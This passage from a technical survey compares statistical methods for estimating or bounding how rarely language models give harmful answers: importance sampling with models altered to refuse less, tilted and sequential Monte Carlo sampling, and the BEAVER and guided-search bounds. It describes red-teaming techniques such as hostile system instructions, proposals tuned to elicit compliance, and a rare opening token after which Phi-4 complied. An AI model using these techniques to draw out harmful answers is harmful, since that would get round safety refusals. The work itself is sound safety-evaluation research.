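If α is above zero, the mixture can produce every token that the original can, which satisfies the condition on support. But the weights can still become large. Each token's ratio P/Q is at most 1/α, and the ratios multiply, so with α = 0.5 the weight could reach 2¹⁰ = 1,024 after ten tokens. If the tester instead chose one of the two models at random for each whole answer, no weight would exceed 1/α, which is 2 in this example.

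The other adjustment is to use the altered copy only for the first few tokens and let the original model write the rest. From the switch onwards both probabilities are the same, so the weight depends only on the opening:

w(r) = Π P(token) / Q(token), over the tokens before the switch

This suits models in which the first tokens largely decide whether the answer is a refusal.

To choose the strength of the alteration, the share α and the switching point, the researchers use the cross-entropy method, an established technique for rare events. They draw k answers from proposals with randomly chosen settings, weight them, and look for the setting φ that minimizes

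L(φ) = −(1/k) × Σ_i w(rᵢ) × J(x, rᵢ) × log Q_φ(rᵢ)

A setting scores well if it gives high probability to the harmful answers in the sample, especially those that the original model would give relatively often. Scoring a new setting takes one pass over the existing answers and no new sampling. Angell and colleagues tuned the settings on a tenth of their requests and then used a single proposal for every request.

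### Checks against plain sampling

Angell and colleagues tested the tuned proposal on the 313 harmful requests and five models from their 10,000-answer survey. They drew 1,000 answers per request from the proposal and compared the estimates with those from the plain samples. Most of the estimates agreed closely, and the tuned estimates approached the reference values faster than plain estimates of the same sample size did. In a separate test with 500 samples, the tuned proposal had a lower average squared error than the untuned alternatives for every model.

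Angell and colleagues repeated the comparison for sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and hallucination (inventing facts), using two of the models and 20 leading but harmless questions for each trait. Another language model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for the trait, and an answer counted if both scores reached 50. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and it helped more with sycophancy, the rarer trait. Overall, they report that their estimates match those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples are enough for probabilities around 0.0001. These counts exclude the answers drawn for tuning, which matter less as more requests share one proposal.

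The plain-sampling reference limits what these comparisons can confirm. A request with a harm probability of one in a million has a 1 percent chance of producing a harmful answer in 10,000 plain samples. Angell and colleagues left out requests whose plain estimate was zero, so the comparison for Olmo-3-7B covers 56 of the 313 requests. Leaving them out also distorts the comparison for rare harm. About one in ten requests with a true probability of 0.00001 would produce a harmful plain answer and be kept, and their reference values would be at least 0.0001. A correct importance-sampling estimate for those requests would look at least ten times too low.

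Angell and colleagues nevertheless report much smaller estimates, including 5.0 × 10⁻¹² for one request to Phi-4. If all 10,000 plain answers to that request were harmless, the upper limit would be 0.0003, which is 60 million times as high. The estimate shows that the harmful answers sampled from the proposal are extremely unlikely under the original model, but other harmful answers may be more likely. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate for the same request is exactly 0, only because none of the proposal's samples were harmful.

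### When a stable estimate is wrong

An estimate can be far too low and still barely change from run to run. This can happen when a model can give two kinds of harmful answer and the proposal distribution often produces one but almost never produces the other.

| Kind of harmful answer | Probability, tested model | Probability, proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00002 | 0.2 | 0.0001 |
| B | 0.00008 | 0.000001 | 80 |

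The true harm probability is 0.0001. A run of 500 samples contains about 100 answers of kind A. In 1,999 runs out of 2,000, it contains none of kind B, and the estimate is about 0.00002, which is five times too low, though its apparent error is 9 percent. In the remaining run, one answer of kind B raises the estimate to about 0.16, which is 1,600 times too high. The estimator is unbiased because the average over all runs is correct, but almost every run underestimates the probability.

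A copy of the model altered to refuse less could have this blind spot. If it seldom starts with a refusal, it will seldom produce answers that refuse first and then comply, like the one Lin and colleagues found, even if these are the original model's most common kind of harmful answer. Tuning may not correct this, because the cross-entropy score uses only harmful answers that have already appeared.

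Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, measured such an error by changing the definition of harm after sampling. They tuned two proposals to find very toxic stories, one with Angell and colleagues' method and one with Zhao and colleagues' method, described below. For the original definition, both estimates were within 8 percent of the reference. When the researchers reused the samples for a broader definition, the estimates were 0.000121 and 0.000113, about 60 percent below the reference value of 0.000289. A security team that revises its definition of harm should therefore tune the proposal again instead of relabelling old samples.

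#### Effective sample size

Testers often check importance sampling with the effective sample size, which measures how evenly the weights are spread over the harmful answers:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

A hundred harmful answers with equal weights have an effective sample size of 100. If ten of them have a weight of 0.0041 and the other ninety have a weight of 0.0001, the effective sample size drops to about 15. With 500 samples, the estimate is 0.0001 in both cases, but the relative standard error, √(1/ESS − 1/n), rises from 9 to 26 percent. A low effective sample size reliably indicates an imprecise estimate, but a high one doesn't show that the estimate is accurate, because the formula uses only the answers that appeared. In the example with kinds A and B, the effective sample size would be 100 in nearly every run.

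Long answers make weights uneven because each weight is the product of one ratio per token. If the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, or roughly 10 percent either way, the effective sample size is about 82 percent of the number of harmful answers drawn after 20 tokens and 14 percent after 200. With a standard deviation of 0.2, it is 0.03 percent after 200 tokens. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) identifies this multiplication as a central difficulty for language models. Switching back to the original model early avoids much of this difficulty.

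Estimation is harder for models that reason before they reply, because the weight must cover the reasoning as well as the reply, which can mean thousands of tokens. Angell and colleagues give the formula for this case but ran experiments only on models without such reasoning.

#### Truncated sampling

Top-k and top-p cuts can violate the support condition. If the proposal applies top-p to its own probabilities, it may exclude a token that the tested model permits, and the estimate then omits every harmful answer containing that token. Mixing the proposal with the original model prevents this if the tester applies the original model's cut before mixing and makes no cut afterward.

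The weights also have to use the tested model's probabilities after its own temperature, cut and rescaling are applied. In the five-opening example of the previous section, top-p of 0.9 removes the compliant opening, so the service's harm probability is zero. A tester who computed the weights from raw probabilities would report about 0.0002.

#### Why an unbiased estimate is not a bound

The estimate is never negative and its average is the true harm probability p, so it exceeds 20 times p in at most 5 percent of runs. Dividing the estimate by 20 therefore gives a 95 percent lower confidence bound on p. For example, an estimate of 0.0001 gives a lower bound of 0.000005. These properties give no similar upper bound, because an estimate can be a thousand times too low in almost every run.

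The tester can put an upper limit on the probability of harm if the weights have a known maximum, as they do when a share α of whole answers is drawn from the original model. A kind of harm with probability b then appears in each draw with probability at least αb. If none of n draws contains it, b is below about 3/(αn) with 95 percent confidence. For 1,000 draws and α = 0.5, the limit is 0.006, the same as 500 samples from the original model alone would give. Importance sampling can make the estimate more precise for harm that the proposal finds, but for harm it misses, the upper limit is little better than the one from the original model's samples alone.

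### Sampling from a tilted distribution

Physicists face a similar problem when they simulate rare events such as chemical reactions. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, adapt their methods to text. Instead of building a second model, they tilt the original distribution with a numerical measure of the answer, φ(r):

p_λ(r) = Pr(r) × exp(−λ × φ(r)) / Z(λ)

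The bias λ sets how strongly the tilt favours low values of φ, and a negative λ favours high ones. Z(λ) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Nobody can compute it directly, since that would mean summing over all answers, but a chain of small edits can still sample from the tilted distribution:

1. Start from an ordinary answer by the model.
2. Cut it at a random position and let the same model write a new ending.
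3. Accept the new version with probability min(1, exp(−λ × [φ(new) − φ(old)])), and otherwise keep the old one.
4. Repeat many times, then increase the bias and continue from the last answer.

With λ = −1, an edit that raises φ is always accepted, and one that lowers it by 2 is accepted 14 percent of the time. The rule doesn't contain the model's own probabilities, because they cancel when the model itself writes the new endings and all answers have the same length. Dorman and colleagues then combine the samples from all the biases, using an established method from physics (MBAR) that solves for the unknown constants Z(λ) together. If a share α_j of the samples comes from bias λ_j, each answer has the weight

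w(r) = 1 / Σ_j [α_j × exp(−λ_j × φ(r)) / Z(λ_j)]

They tested this on TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on simple children's stories, with 100-token continuations of one prompt. They estimated how often a continuation would be unusually hard to read, by a formula based on word and sentence length, and how often it would have an unusually high or low likelihood. For each measure they also drew 4.2 million plain continuations, which used about as many tokens as the tilted method.

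The tilted method reached values orders of magnitude rarer than plain sampling could, with narrower intervals in the tails. There was no independent reference for the rarest values, so Dorman and colleagues checked whether the estimates had settled by recomputing them from only the first half of each run. Most changed little, but some in the tails changed by almost their full size. They conclude that those estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude. They also found that many of the texts with extreme readability scores repeated one syllable dozens of times. The readability formula rated these nonsense texts as very difficult.

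The main obstacle to using this method for harm is that a yes-or-no judge gives φ only two values, so φ does not rise as answers get closer to harm. The chain has to find its first harmful answer among ordinary endings generated by the original model, which happens about as rarely as in plain sampling. Dorman and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend a graded substitute, such as a count of suspicious words. Chains can also get stuck at an extreme answer, because almost every new ending is less extreme and is rejected. In a comparison by Yang and colleagues, the method found no examples of events with verified probabilities below about 0.00001.

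### Choosing among half-written answers

Another approach is to write many answers in parallel and keep moving effort to the promising ones. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, do this with a learned "twist function", ψ, which predicts from a partial answer how likely the finished one is to be harmful. The program extends K partial answers by one token and gives each a weight:

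w_t = [P(token t) / q(token t)] × [ψ(text up to t) / ψ(text up to t − 1)]

Here q is the distribution from which it draws the token. It then copies partial answers with high weights and drops those with low ones. At the last token the judge's verdict replaces the prediction in the numerator. Multiplying the average weights of all the steps gives the estimate:

p̂ = Π_t (average of w_t over the K partial answers)

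In the first section's example, 3 percent of openings are compliant, and half of those lead to harm. A perfect twist function gives a refusal the value 0 and a compliant opening 0.5. If q is the original model, the expected average weight in the first step is 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.015, and only compliant openings survive resampling. In the second step, harmful endings have a weight of 1/0.5 = 2 and harmless ones 0, so the average is about 1. The product of the two averages is about 0.015, the correct harm probability.

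The estimate is unbiased even if the twist function is poor, but its variance depends heavily on how good that function is. Zhao and colleagues tested the method on a small story-writing model, counting stories to which a classifier assigned a more than 99 percent probability of being toxic. Plain sampling could take hundreds of thousands of draws to find one. They needed orders of magnitude fewer samples for a precise estimate when they also used the twist function to choose tokens, instead of sampling tokens from the original model.

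They also let the tester check the estimate. The average logarithm of an unbiased estimate is never above the logarithm of the true value, so runs tend to give estimates that are too low. With one harmful answer sampled from the original model's distribution over harmful answers, the tester can do modified runs that always keep this answer, and their average logarithm is never below that of the true value. If the two averages are close, the estimate is reliable. This check is unavailable when harm is extremely rare, because the tester then has no such answer.

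#### Splitting without a proposal

Liu and colleagues drop the learned function and draw every token from the original model. Their method, weighted ensemble sampling, starts N partial answers with a weight of 1/N each. At set points it groups similar answers, gives each group about the same number of copies, and divides the group's total weight among its copies. If 98 of 100 partial answers were refusals and 2 were compliant, it would continue with 50 refusals that share a weight of 0.98 and 50 compliant answers that share 0.02. The estimate is the total weight of the harmful answers at the end. It is unbiased however the groups are formed, and the samples can be reused if the definition of harm changes. In the test with the broader definition, the best versions stayed within about 3 percent of the reference.

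The method can only copy promising openings that the original model has already produced. If harm requires a compliant opening with a probability of 0.0001, about 90 percent of runs with 1,024 partial answers will contain none. The method should therefore work best where harm develops gradually, and less well on models whose first tokens determine whether they refuse.

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on toxic stories with 14,336 samples per run. The last row of the table is a calculation for plain sampling with the same number of samples.

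| Method | Average estimate (× 10⁻⁵) | Spread between runs (× 10⁻⁵) | Runs that returned zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues' method | 1.37 | 4.31 | 12.5% |
| Angell and colleagues' method | 1.67 | 3.72 | 10.9% |
| Weighted ensemble, grouped by toxicity score | 1.86 | 4.79 | 5.9% |
| Weighted ensemble, grouped first by the model's internal state | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.9% |
| Plain sampling (calculated) | 1.24 | 2.94 | 84% |

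The reference value, 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, comes from only 13 toxic stories among about a million plain samples. Its 95 percent interval runs from about 0.7 to 2.1 × 10⁻⁵, so the table can't show which average is most accurate. In every row but one, the spread is more than twice the average, and three of the methods have a larger spread than plain sampling. Plain sampling still isn't better, because it would return zero in most runs. The other methods usually return a nonzero estimate, but occasional estimates that are far too high inflate their spread.

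Which of these is better depends on how much harm each error does. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, face the same problem with a different quantity, the chance that a particular token is a model's most probable next token on a random prompt. Scores based on the logarithm of an estimate are not finite when the estimate is zero, so they propose a score that stays finite and lets the tester penalize underestimates more than overestimates. In their experiments, the best method changed with the penalty. A security team that fears a missed danger more than a false alarm would therefore want the estimator that scores best when underestimates are penalized more.

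Liu and colleagues also tested harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, with 1,024 samples per run. The main results cover three categories in which harmful answers are not very rare, with probabilities of 0.026, 0.038 and 0.0025. Estimates from the better version of their method had a spread of 20, 20 and 27 percent of the reference value. Plain sampling with the same budget would have had a spread of about 19, 16 and 62 percent, so the method helped only in the rarest category. It beat Angell and colleagues' method in all three, but the comparison is weak because the altered proposals gave harmful answers less often than the original model did in the two more common categories, which suggests they were poorly tuned.

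#### Checked estimates down to one in a billion

Yang and colleagues provide the best evidence that importance sampling can work at much lower probabilities. They adjust the weights of a copy of the model to make the event more common, while a penalty keeps the copy close to the original. The penalty becomes stricter when the effective sample size drops. They tested more than 300 events on GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma 2 with 2.6 billion parameters. They chose events whose probabilities they could establish independently, some as low as 10⁻⁹.

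For events that depend on particular tokens appearing, with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, counting the training it requires. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95 percent of the estimates for events below 10⁻⁷ were within a factor of about 16 (1.2 orders of magnitude) of the true probability. That is precise enough to distinguish one in a billion from one in a million. But these events are much simpler than harmful advice, and both models are small and old, so the result doesn't validate estimates of 10⁻⁹ for harm from current systems.

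### What access each method needs

Plain sampling works on any model that answers questions. The other methods need more.

| Method | Access to the tested model | Also needed |
|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Weights and token probabilities | Harmful answers for tuning |
| Yang and colleagues | Weights, including the ability to train a copy | A smooth signal that points towards the event |
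| Zhao and colleagues | Token probabilities and control over each token | Training for the twist function |
| Dorman and colleagues | Continuation of partial answers | A graded measure of harm |
| Liu and colleagues | Continuation of partial answers; internal states for the better version | A score for partial answers |

Dorman and colleagues write that their method needs only the model's completions and could run through a standard commercial interface, but it requires the model to continue answers that have been cut short, as does the weighted ensemble. Outside testers of Claude Fable 5.2 can use neither method, because they cannot write the beginning of its answer. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents a method for models that reveal only their outputs. It multiplies the conditional probabilities of a series of increasingly severe events, so that one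 in a million could become six steps of one in ten. This method also requires a graded measure of severity.

For most leading commercial models, only the developer and testers it gives special access can use the methods that estimate very small probabilities of harm from few samples.

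## Bounds on the harm probability that can be proved

Importance sampling can underestimate the harm probability in almost every run, and a 95 percent limit from plain sampling can be wrong in up to one test in 20. A tester who can read the model's token probabilities can avoid both risks. A program searches part of the tree of possible answers and tracks the probability of the part it has not reached. This gives a lower and an upper limit, called sound bounds, and the harm probability must lie between them for the given judge and decoding settings.

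### Resolved and open probability

Suppose a program has found harmless answers with a total likelihood of 0.95 and harmful answers with a total likelihood of 0.001. The remaining 0.049 belongs to answers it has not judged. If all of those are harmless, the harm probability is 0.001, and if all of them are harmful, it is 0.05. Therefore

harmful part ≤ harm probability ≤ harmful part + open part

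0.001 ≤ p ≤ 0.001 + 0.049 = 0.05

More searching can only narrow this range and doesn't show which values inside it are likely, so the midpoint is not an estimate of the harm probability. A tester whose threshold is 10 percent can pass this prompt, but one whose threshold is 1 percent has to keep searching.

The upper bound takes far more work than the lower one. Finding a single harmful answer raises the lower bound above zero. To prove that the harm probability is at most one in a million, the program must find harmless answers whose probabilities add up to at least 99.9999 percent.

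*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) introduced LLMChecker, an early program of this kind. At each step, LLMChecker keeps the most likely tokens until they reach a set number or a set share of the probability, and it assigns the remaining probability to separate end states. An established verification program then computes the exact probability of an outcome such as biased text within the part of the tree that was kept.

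### BEAVER's search order

BEAVER, which Wadhwa and colleagues published in December 2025 and revised in 2026, has no fixed tree shape. It always works on the likeliest text that is still open:

1. Start with the empty answer, which has a likelihood of 1.
2. Take the open text with the highest likelihood.
3. If it is a complete answer, judge it and add its likelihood to the harmful or the harmless total.
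4. If it is incomplete, run the model once to get the probability of every possible next token, and replace the text with all its one-token extensions.
5. Repeat until no open text has a likelihood above a set tolerance, or until the budget of model calls runs out.

Only step 3 narrows the range. Step 4 leaves it unchanged because the probabilities of the extensions add up to the probability of the text they replace. BEAVER reports the probability of an acceptable answer, so the figures here are one minus those it reports.

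In the first section's example, a refusal has probability 0.97, and the compliant openings A and B have probabilities 0.02 and 0.01. Half the continuations of each compliant opening are harmful. If every opening and continuation is one token long and a refusal is complete after its first token, the search needs three model calls.

| After | Harmful | Harmless | Open | Range for the harm probability |
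|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Call 1, refusal judged | 0 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0 to 0.03 |
| Call 2, both versions of A judged | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.02 |
| Call 3, both versions of B judged | 0.015 | 0.985 | 0 | exactly 0.015 |

The tolerance applies to each open text separately, so it does not limit the width of the range. With a tolerance of 0.015, BEAVER would stop after the second call without judging the two versions of A, because each has a likelihood of only 0.01. These two versions and opening B would leave a total likelihood of 0.03 open, twice the tolerance.

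#### Why this order needs the fewest calls

Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no search that starts from the empty answer and expands one text per model call can reach a given tolerance in fewer calls. The proof uses the fact that adding tokens never raises a text's likelihood.

To reach the tolerance, any search must expand every incomplete text whose likelihood is above it, and BEAVER expands only those texts. If a search has not expanded such a text, then the text or some beginning of it is still open. A beginning is at least as likely as the text itself, so the search has not yet reached the tolerance. BEAVER expands no other texts because it always takes the likeliest open text and stops when that text's likelihood is at or below the tolerance.

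The tolerance also limits the number of model calls, as a fixed threshold does for a jailbreak oracle. With a tolerance of 0.001, BEAVER expands fewer than 1,000 texts of each length, so it needs fewer than 32,000 calls for answers of up to 32 tokens.

The proof concerns the tolerance, but a tester usually wants a narrow range or a verdict, and another order can sometimes reach those sooner. For example, if an open text with likelihood 0.3 splits into thousands of unlikely answers, expanding it first gains nothing for a long time, while expanding a text with likelihood 0.2 that leads to a single answer would narrow the range by 0.2 after one call. Wadhwa and colleagues tried an order that favours branches where the program has already found violations. In their insecure-code test with Qwen3-4B, it left 122 prompts undecided instead of 143 but took 30 percent more calls.

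#### Shortcuts that keep the bounds sound

Storing every extension would be impractical with vocabularies of around 150,000 tokens. BEAVER keeps at most the 500 most likely next tokens, or fewer if they hold 99 percent of the probability, and at most 10,000 open texts in total. The jailbreak oracle's search program, Boa, can return Unsat after dropping a branch that contains a qualifying answer. BEAVER avoids this kind of error by counting everything it drops as open.

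The dropped share averaged 0.15 percent in the privacy test, 2.4 percent for insecure code and 1.8 percent for toxicity. The upper bound on the harm probability cannot fall below this share, so with these settings BEAVER usually cannot prove that harm is rare, however long it runs.

### What BEAVER proved about five models

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with public weights, from 4 to 70 billion parameters, on 300 prompts for each of three tasks. Each prompt combined an ordinary test request with system instructions written to push the model into a violation.

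- In the privacy task, the model completes a person's email address. An answer is a violation if it contains one of 3,294 real addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of company emails. Answers have at most 16 tokens.
- In the insecure-code task, the model continues a C or C++ program, and a set of pattern-matching rules looks for known weaknesses. Answers have at most 32 tokens.
- In the toxicity task, the model finishes a sentence. An answer is a violation if a classifier gives any beginning of it a toxicity score of at least 0.5. Answers again have at most 32 tokens.

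A prompt counts as risky if BEAVER proves that more than 10 percent of answers are violations, as safe if it proves that at most 10 percent are, and as open if it proves neither. The tolerance was 0.01 for privacy and 0.001 for the other tasks, with budgets of 500 and 2,500 model calls per prompt.

| Model | Privacy: risky / safe / open | Insecure code: risky / safe / open | Toxicity: risky / safe / open |
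|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

These results are of little use for judging rare harm. A prompt that leads to a violation in one answer out of 12 counts as safe, and so would most of the requests for which Angell and colleagues needed thousands of samples to find a harmful answer. The risky verdicts are strong evidence that models fail often under hostile instructions. For example, the proven range for Gemma-3-12B's share of toxic answers is 68 to 97 percent, averaged over the toxicity prompts.

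The privacy results are the most precise because an email address is short and the models usually put most of their probability on a few candidates. BEAVER used about 19 model calls per prompt, and the average range for Qwen3-4B was 0.4 percentage points wide. In the insecure-code test, it used about 1,140 calls per prompt and left 694 of the 1,500 model-prompt pairs unresolved.

#### The sampling baseline

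The main baseline for BEAVER in these tests was a program that draws complete answers at random, judges each new one and adds its likelihood to the harmful or harmless total. The baseline's bounds are also sound, but a repeated answer adds nothing to either total, and the program generates every answer from the first token, even when many answers share the same beginning.

Across all five models, the baseline left 889 insecure-code prompts and 1,172 toxicity prompts undecided, while BEAVER left 694 and 313. BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many toxicity prompts risky as the baseline did, with less than a quarter of the model calls. In the privacy test, the two programs' verdicts were nearly the same, but the baseline used 13 times as many calls.

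This comparison does not show that BEAVER is more efficient than ordinary Monte Carlo sampling, which only counts harmful answers. If 29 sampled answers are all harmless, the 95 percent upper limit on the harm probability is just below 10 percent. With 32 tokens per answer, that takes at most 928 model calls, fewer than BEAVER's average for insecure code. A tester who accepts a 5 percent chance of error could therefore reach a verdict on many of the prompts that BEAVER leaves undecided. BEAVER's advantage is that its verdict does not depend on which answers happen to be sampled.

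A verdict can still depend on rounding. When Wadhwa and colleagues repeated runs with the same settings, three to six of 300 verdicts changed because the server returned slightly different probabilities each time. A change from open to safe is not a contradiction, but a proof based on computed probabilities strictly holds only for the probabilities the program received.

#### Tighter tolerances and narrower decoding

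Lowering the tolerance narrows the range, but slowly. Wadhwa and colleagues measured the range's average width for Qwen3-4B at three tolerances, with a budget large enough for every prompt to reach all three.

| Tolerance | Insecure code: width, calls per prompt | Toxicity: width, calls per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.393, 219 | 0.268, 82 |
| 0.001 | 0.247, 1,161 | 0.224, 561 |
| 0.0001 | 0.153, 6,126 | 0.178, 4,068 |

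Each tenfold reduction in tolerance requires five to seven times as many calls. For insecure code, it narrows the gap between the bounds by a little under 40 percent. If that trend continued, narrowing the gap to one percentage point would require tens of millions of calls per prompt, for answers of only 32 tokens.

The decoding method makes a larger difference. The main results apply only to temperature 1 without truncation. When Wadhwa and colleagues verified Qwen3-4B at temperature 0.7 with top-p of 0.8 and top-k of 20, the number of open insecure-code prompts fell from 144 to 9, and the average width of the bounds fell to 0.011. A developer whose service uses such settings can verify the model under those same settings, with about a quarter of the computation.

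### A lower bound from a guided search

Nazeri and colleagues search only for harmful answers and give up the upper bound. Their program scores each partial answer by its likelihood and by how closely the model's internal activations resemble those for harmful answers. To measure this resemblance, they take 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the same prompt from an unrestricted model and calculate the difference between the two groups' average activations.

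The program repeatedly generates the most probable extensions of the partial answer with the highest score. When the judge labels a text harmful, the program adds the text's likelihood to the lower bound and stops extending that text. This search uses half the budget. The program uses the other half to extend promising texts, adding the most probable next token each time, until the judge labels them harmful or they reach the maximum length.

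The bound stays correct even if the guide is wrong, because the guide's score only determines where the program searches. The program adds a text's likelihood to the bound only if the judge has labelled that text harmful. With a bad guide, the program finds less of the harmful text, so the bound is lower. As with importance sampling, the likelihoods must come from the decoding method under test, including any top-k cut.

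#### Harm that later text cannot undo

Stopping at a harmful beginning is valid only if every continuation is also harmful. A judge that checks for forbidden words meets this condition, because later text cannot remove a word. A judge that assesses the purpose of the whole answer may not meet it, because an answer could begin with a fraudulent message and then explain how to recognize it as a fraud.

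Suppose such a beginning has a probability of 0.01, and 60 percent of the time the model continues it into a harmless warning. The beginning then contributes 0.004 to the true harm probability, but the program would add 0.01, so the "lower bound" could exceed the true value.

BEAVER's basic version avoids the problem by checking only complete answers. BEAVER can also check the beginnings of answers to save time, but then the same condition must hold. Wadhwa and colleagues ensure that it holds for toxicity by counting an answer as a violation if any beginning of it is toxic, and they assume that it holds for insecure code.

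#### Seven prompts and very small bounds

Nazeri and colleagues ran seven experiments, each with one prompt and one of three models: Phi-4, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. The prompts asked for the ingredients of an explosive, tools for breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, or ways to rob a bank. They report judging the answers with lists of telltale words. Answers could have up to 128 tokens, and each method could generate 1,000 tokens in total, so plain sampling produced only a few dozen answers in most cases.

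The table shows four results at temperature 1, with the program keeping 20 extensions per step. The sampling limit is the lower end of a 95 percent Clopper-Pearson interval.

| Model and topic | Share harmful in plain sampling | Lower limit from sampling | Sound lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, explosive | 0 | 0 | 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Llama 3.2 3B, explosive | 0 | 0 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama 3.1 8B, bank robbery | 2.5% | 0.0006 | 8.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
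| Llama 3.1 8B, Wi-Fi | 10% | 0.027 | 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

In the first two rows, the guided search found harmful answers that plain sampling missed. In the last row, a tenth of the sampled answers were harmful, yet the sound bound is almost 50 trillion times lower than the limit from sampling. Both bounds are correct, but anyone who treated the sound bound as an estimate would conclude that a common failure almost never happens.

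The bounds also depend heavily on how the program searches. For Llama 3.1 8B and the explosive prompt, the bound at temperature 1 rose from 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ to 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ when the program kept 20 extensions per step instead of ten. Differences between models in these bounds would therefore mostly reflect how well the searches went.

Nazeri and colleagues conclude from the harmful answers they found that a model cannot be certified as safe. This holds if "safe" means that harm is impossible, but no model meets that standard under temperature sampling without truncation. A bound of 10⁻¹⁴ does not count against a model whose threshold is one in a million. The harmful answers may be more useful than the bound, because developers can train against the weaknesses they reveal. For Phi-4, the search found an odd opening token that was improbable but consistently among the ten most likely, and the model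 complied after it.

#### BEAVER's comparison

Wadhwa and colleagues wrote their own implementation of this guided search and ran it on 50 prompts per task with two models. For each prompt, they limited the search to the number of calls BEAVER had used.

| Task and model | Proved risky by BEAVER | Proved risky by guided search | Left open by BEAVER | Left open by guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
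| Insecure code, Qwen3-4B | 19 | 12 | 21 | 38 |
| Insecure code, Gemma-3-12B | 18 | 13 | 21 | 37 |
| Toxicity, Qwen3-4B | 8 | 6 | 20 | 44 |
| Toxicity, Gemma-3-12B | 47 | 20 | 3 | 30 |

BEAVER did better in every row, and only BEAVER can prove a prompt safe. But the test was whether more than 10 percent of answers were violations. BEAVER examines the most likely answers first, and when harm is that common, they include much of it. The guided search is meant for rare harm. If compliance begins with an opening of likelihood 0.0001, BEAVER with a tolerance of 0.001 never expands that opening, so its lower bound stays at zero. A guided search may expand the opening early. These experiments did not compare the two methods on such prompts.

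Bounds from partial enumeration are sound in any search order, so one program could use some of its calls on the most likely text to lower the upper bound and the rest on suspicious text to raise the lower bound.

### Why long answers defeat the upper bound

All these searches have trouble with ordinary free text because the probability spreads over too many answers. With a branching factor of 1.65, or half a nat of entropy per token (a nat is the unit based on natural logarithms), a typical 200-token answer has a likelihood of about

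e^(−0.5 × 200) = e⁻¹⁰⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴

If all answers are about this unlikely, each one's probability is far below a tolerance of 0.001. BEAVER would stop without judging any complete answer, and its bounds on the harm probability would still be 0 and 1. Resolving 95 percent of the probability would require judging about 2.5 × 10⁴³ answers, regardless of the order.

Half a nat is realistic. Yang and colleagues measured about 0.2 to 0.3 nats per token for chat and reasoning models on science questions at temperature 0.6 with top-p of 0.9, and almost 0.8 for a chat-trained model writing stories at temperature 1.

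| Entropy per token | Typical likelihood of a 200-token answer | Length at which typical text falls below 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 nats | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 35 tokens |
| 0.5 nats | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 14 tokens |
| 0.8 nats | 3 × 10⁻⁷⁰ | 9 tokens |

At half a nat, dividing the tolerance by ten lets the search follow typical text for only about five more tokens.

#### What early judging can and cannot do

A search can handle longer answers if it can close a branch before the answer ends. Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that suggests computer commands, some of them forbidden. If BEAVER checks only complete answers, it bounds the probability of a forbidden command between 0.09 and 0.42 after eight calls. If it closes a branch as soon as a forbidden command appears, the range is 0.17 to 0.42 after five calls.

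The upper bound is 0.42 in both cases. A harmful beginning can be enough to classify an answer, but a harmless one usually isn't, because the answer may turn harmful later. Judging answers early therefore helps much more to prove that a model is dangerous than to prove that it is safe. The toxicity results fit this pattern. BEAVER left 18 to 38 prompts unresolved for the three models that were most often toxic, but 104 and 133 for the two that were least often toxic.

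Even refusals can vary too much for BEAVER to prove them safe. Wadhwa and colleagues also tested two models that reason before they answer. They sampled the reasoning and used BEAVER to bound the answers that could follow it. In the toxicity task, one model's reasoning ended 301 times in a decision to refuse, but BEAVER could prove the answers that followed safe in only one of those cases. The refusals had many possible wordings, each with a likelihood below the tolerance.

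#### Shorter answers

Capping the answer length makes the tree manageable but changes what the bounds cover. BEAVER treats an answer that reaches 32 tokens as complete. If later text cannot undo harm, a lower bound for the first 32 tokens also holds for longer answers, but an upper bound does not, because an answer that is harmless for 32 tokens can become harmful at token 100.

*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) cuts the tree much further, to eight tokens with at most two options at each step, and treats everything outside it as unknown. If the two options always held at least 99 percent of the probability, the tree would cover at least 0.99⁸, or 92 percent, of the total probability of eight-token openings. Over 200 tokens, the same rule would guarantee only 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13 percent. These guarantees don't hold if the two options have less than 99 percent of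 the probability at some steps.

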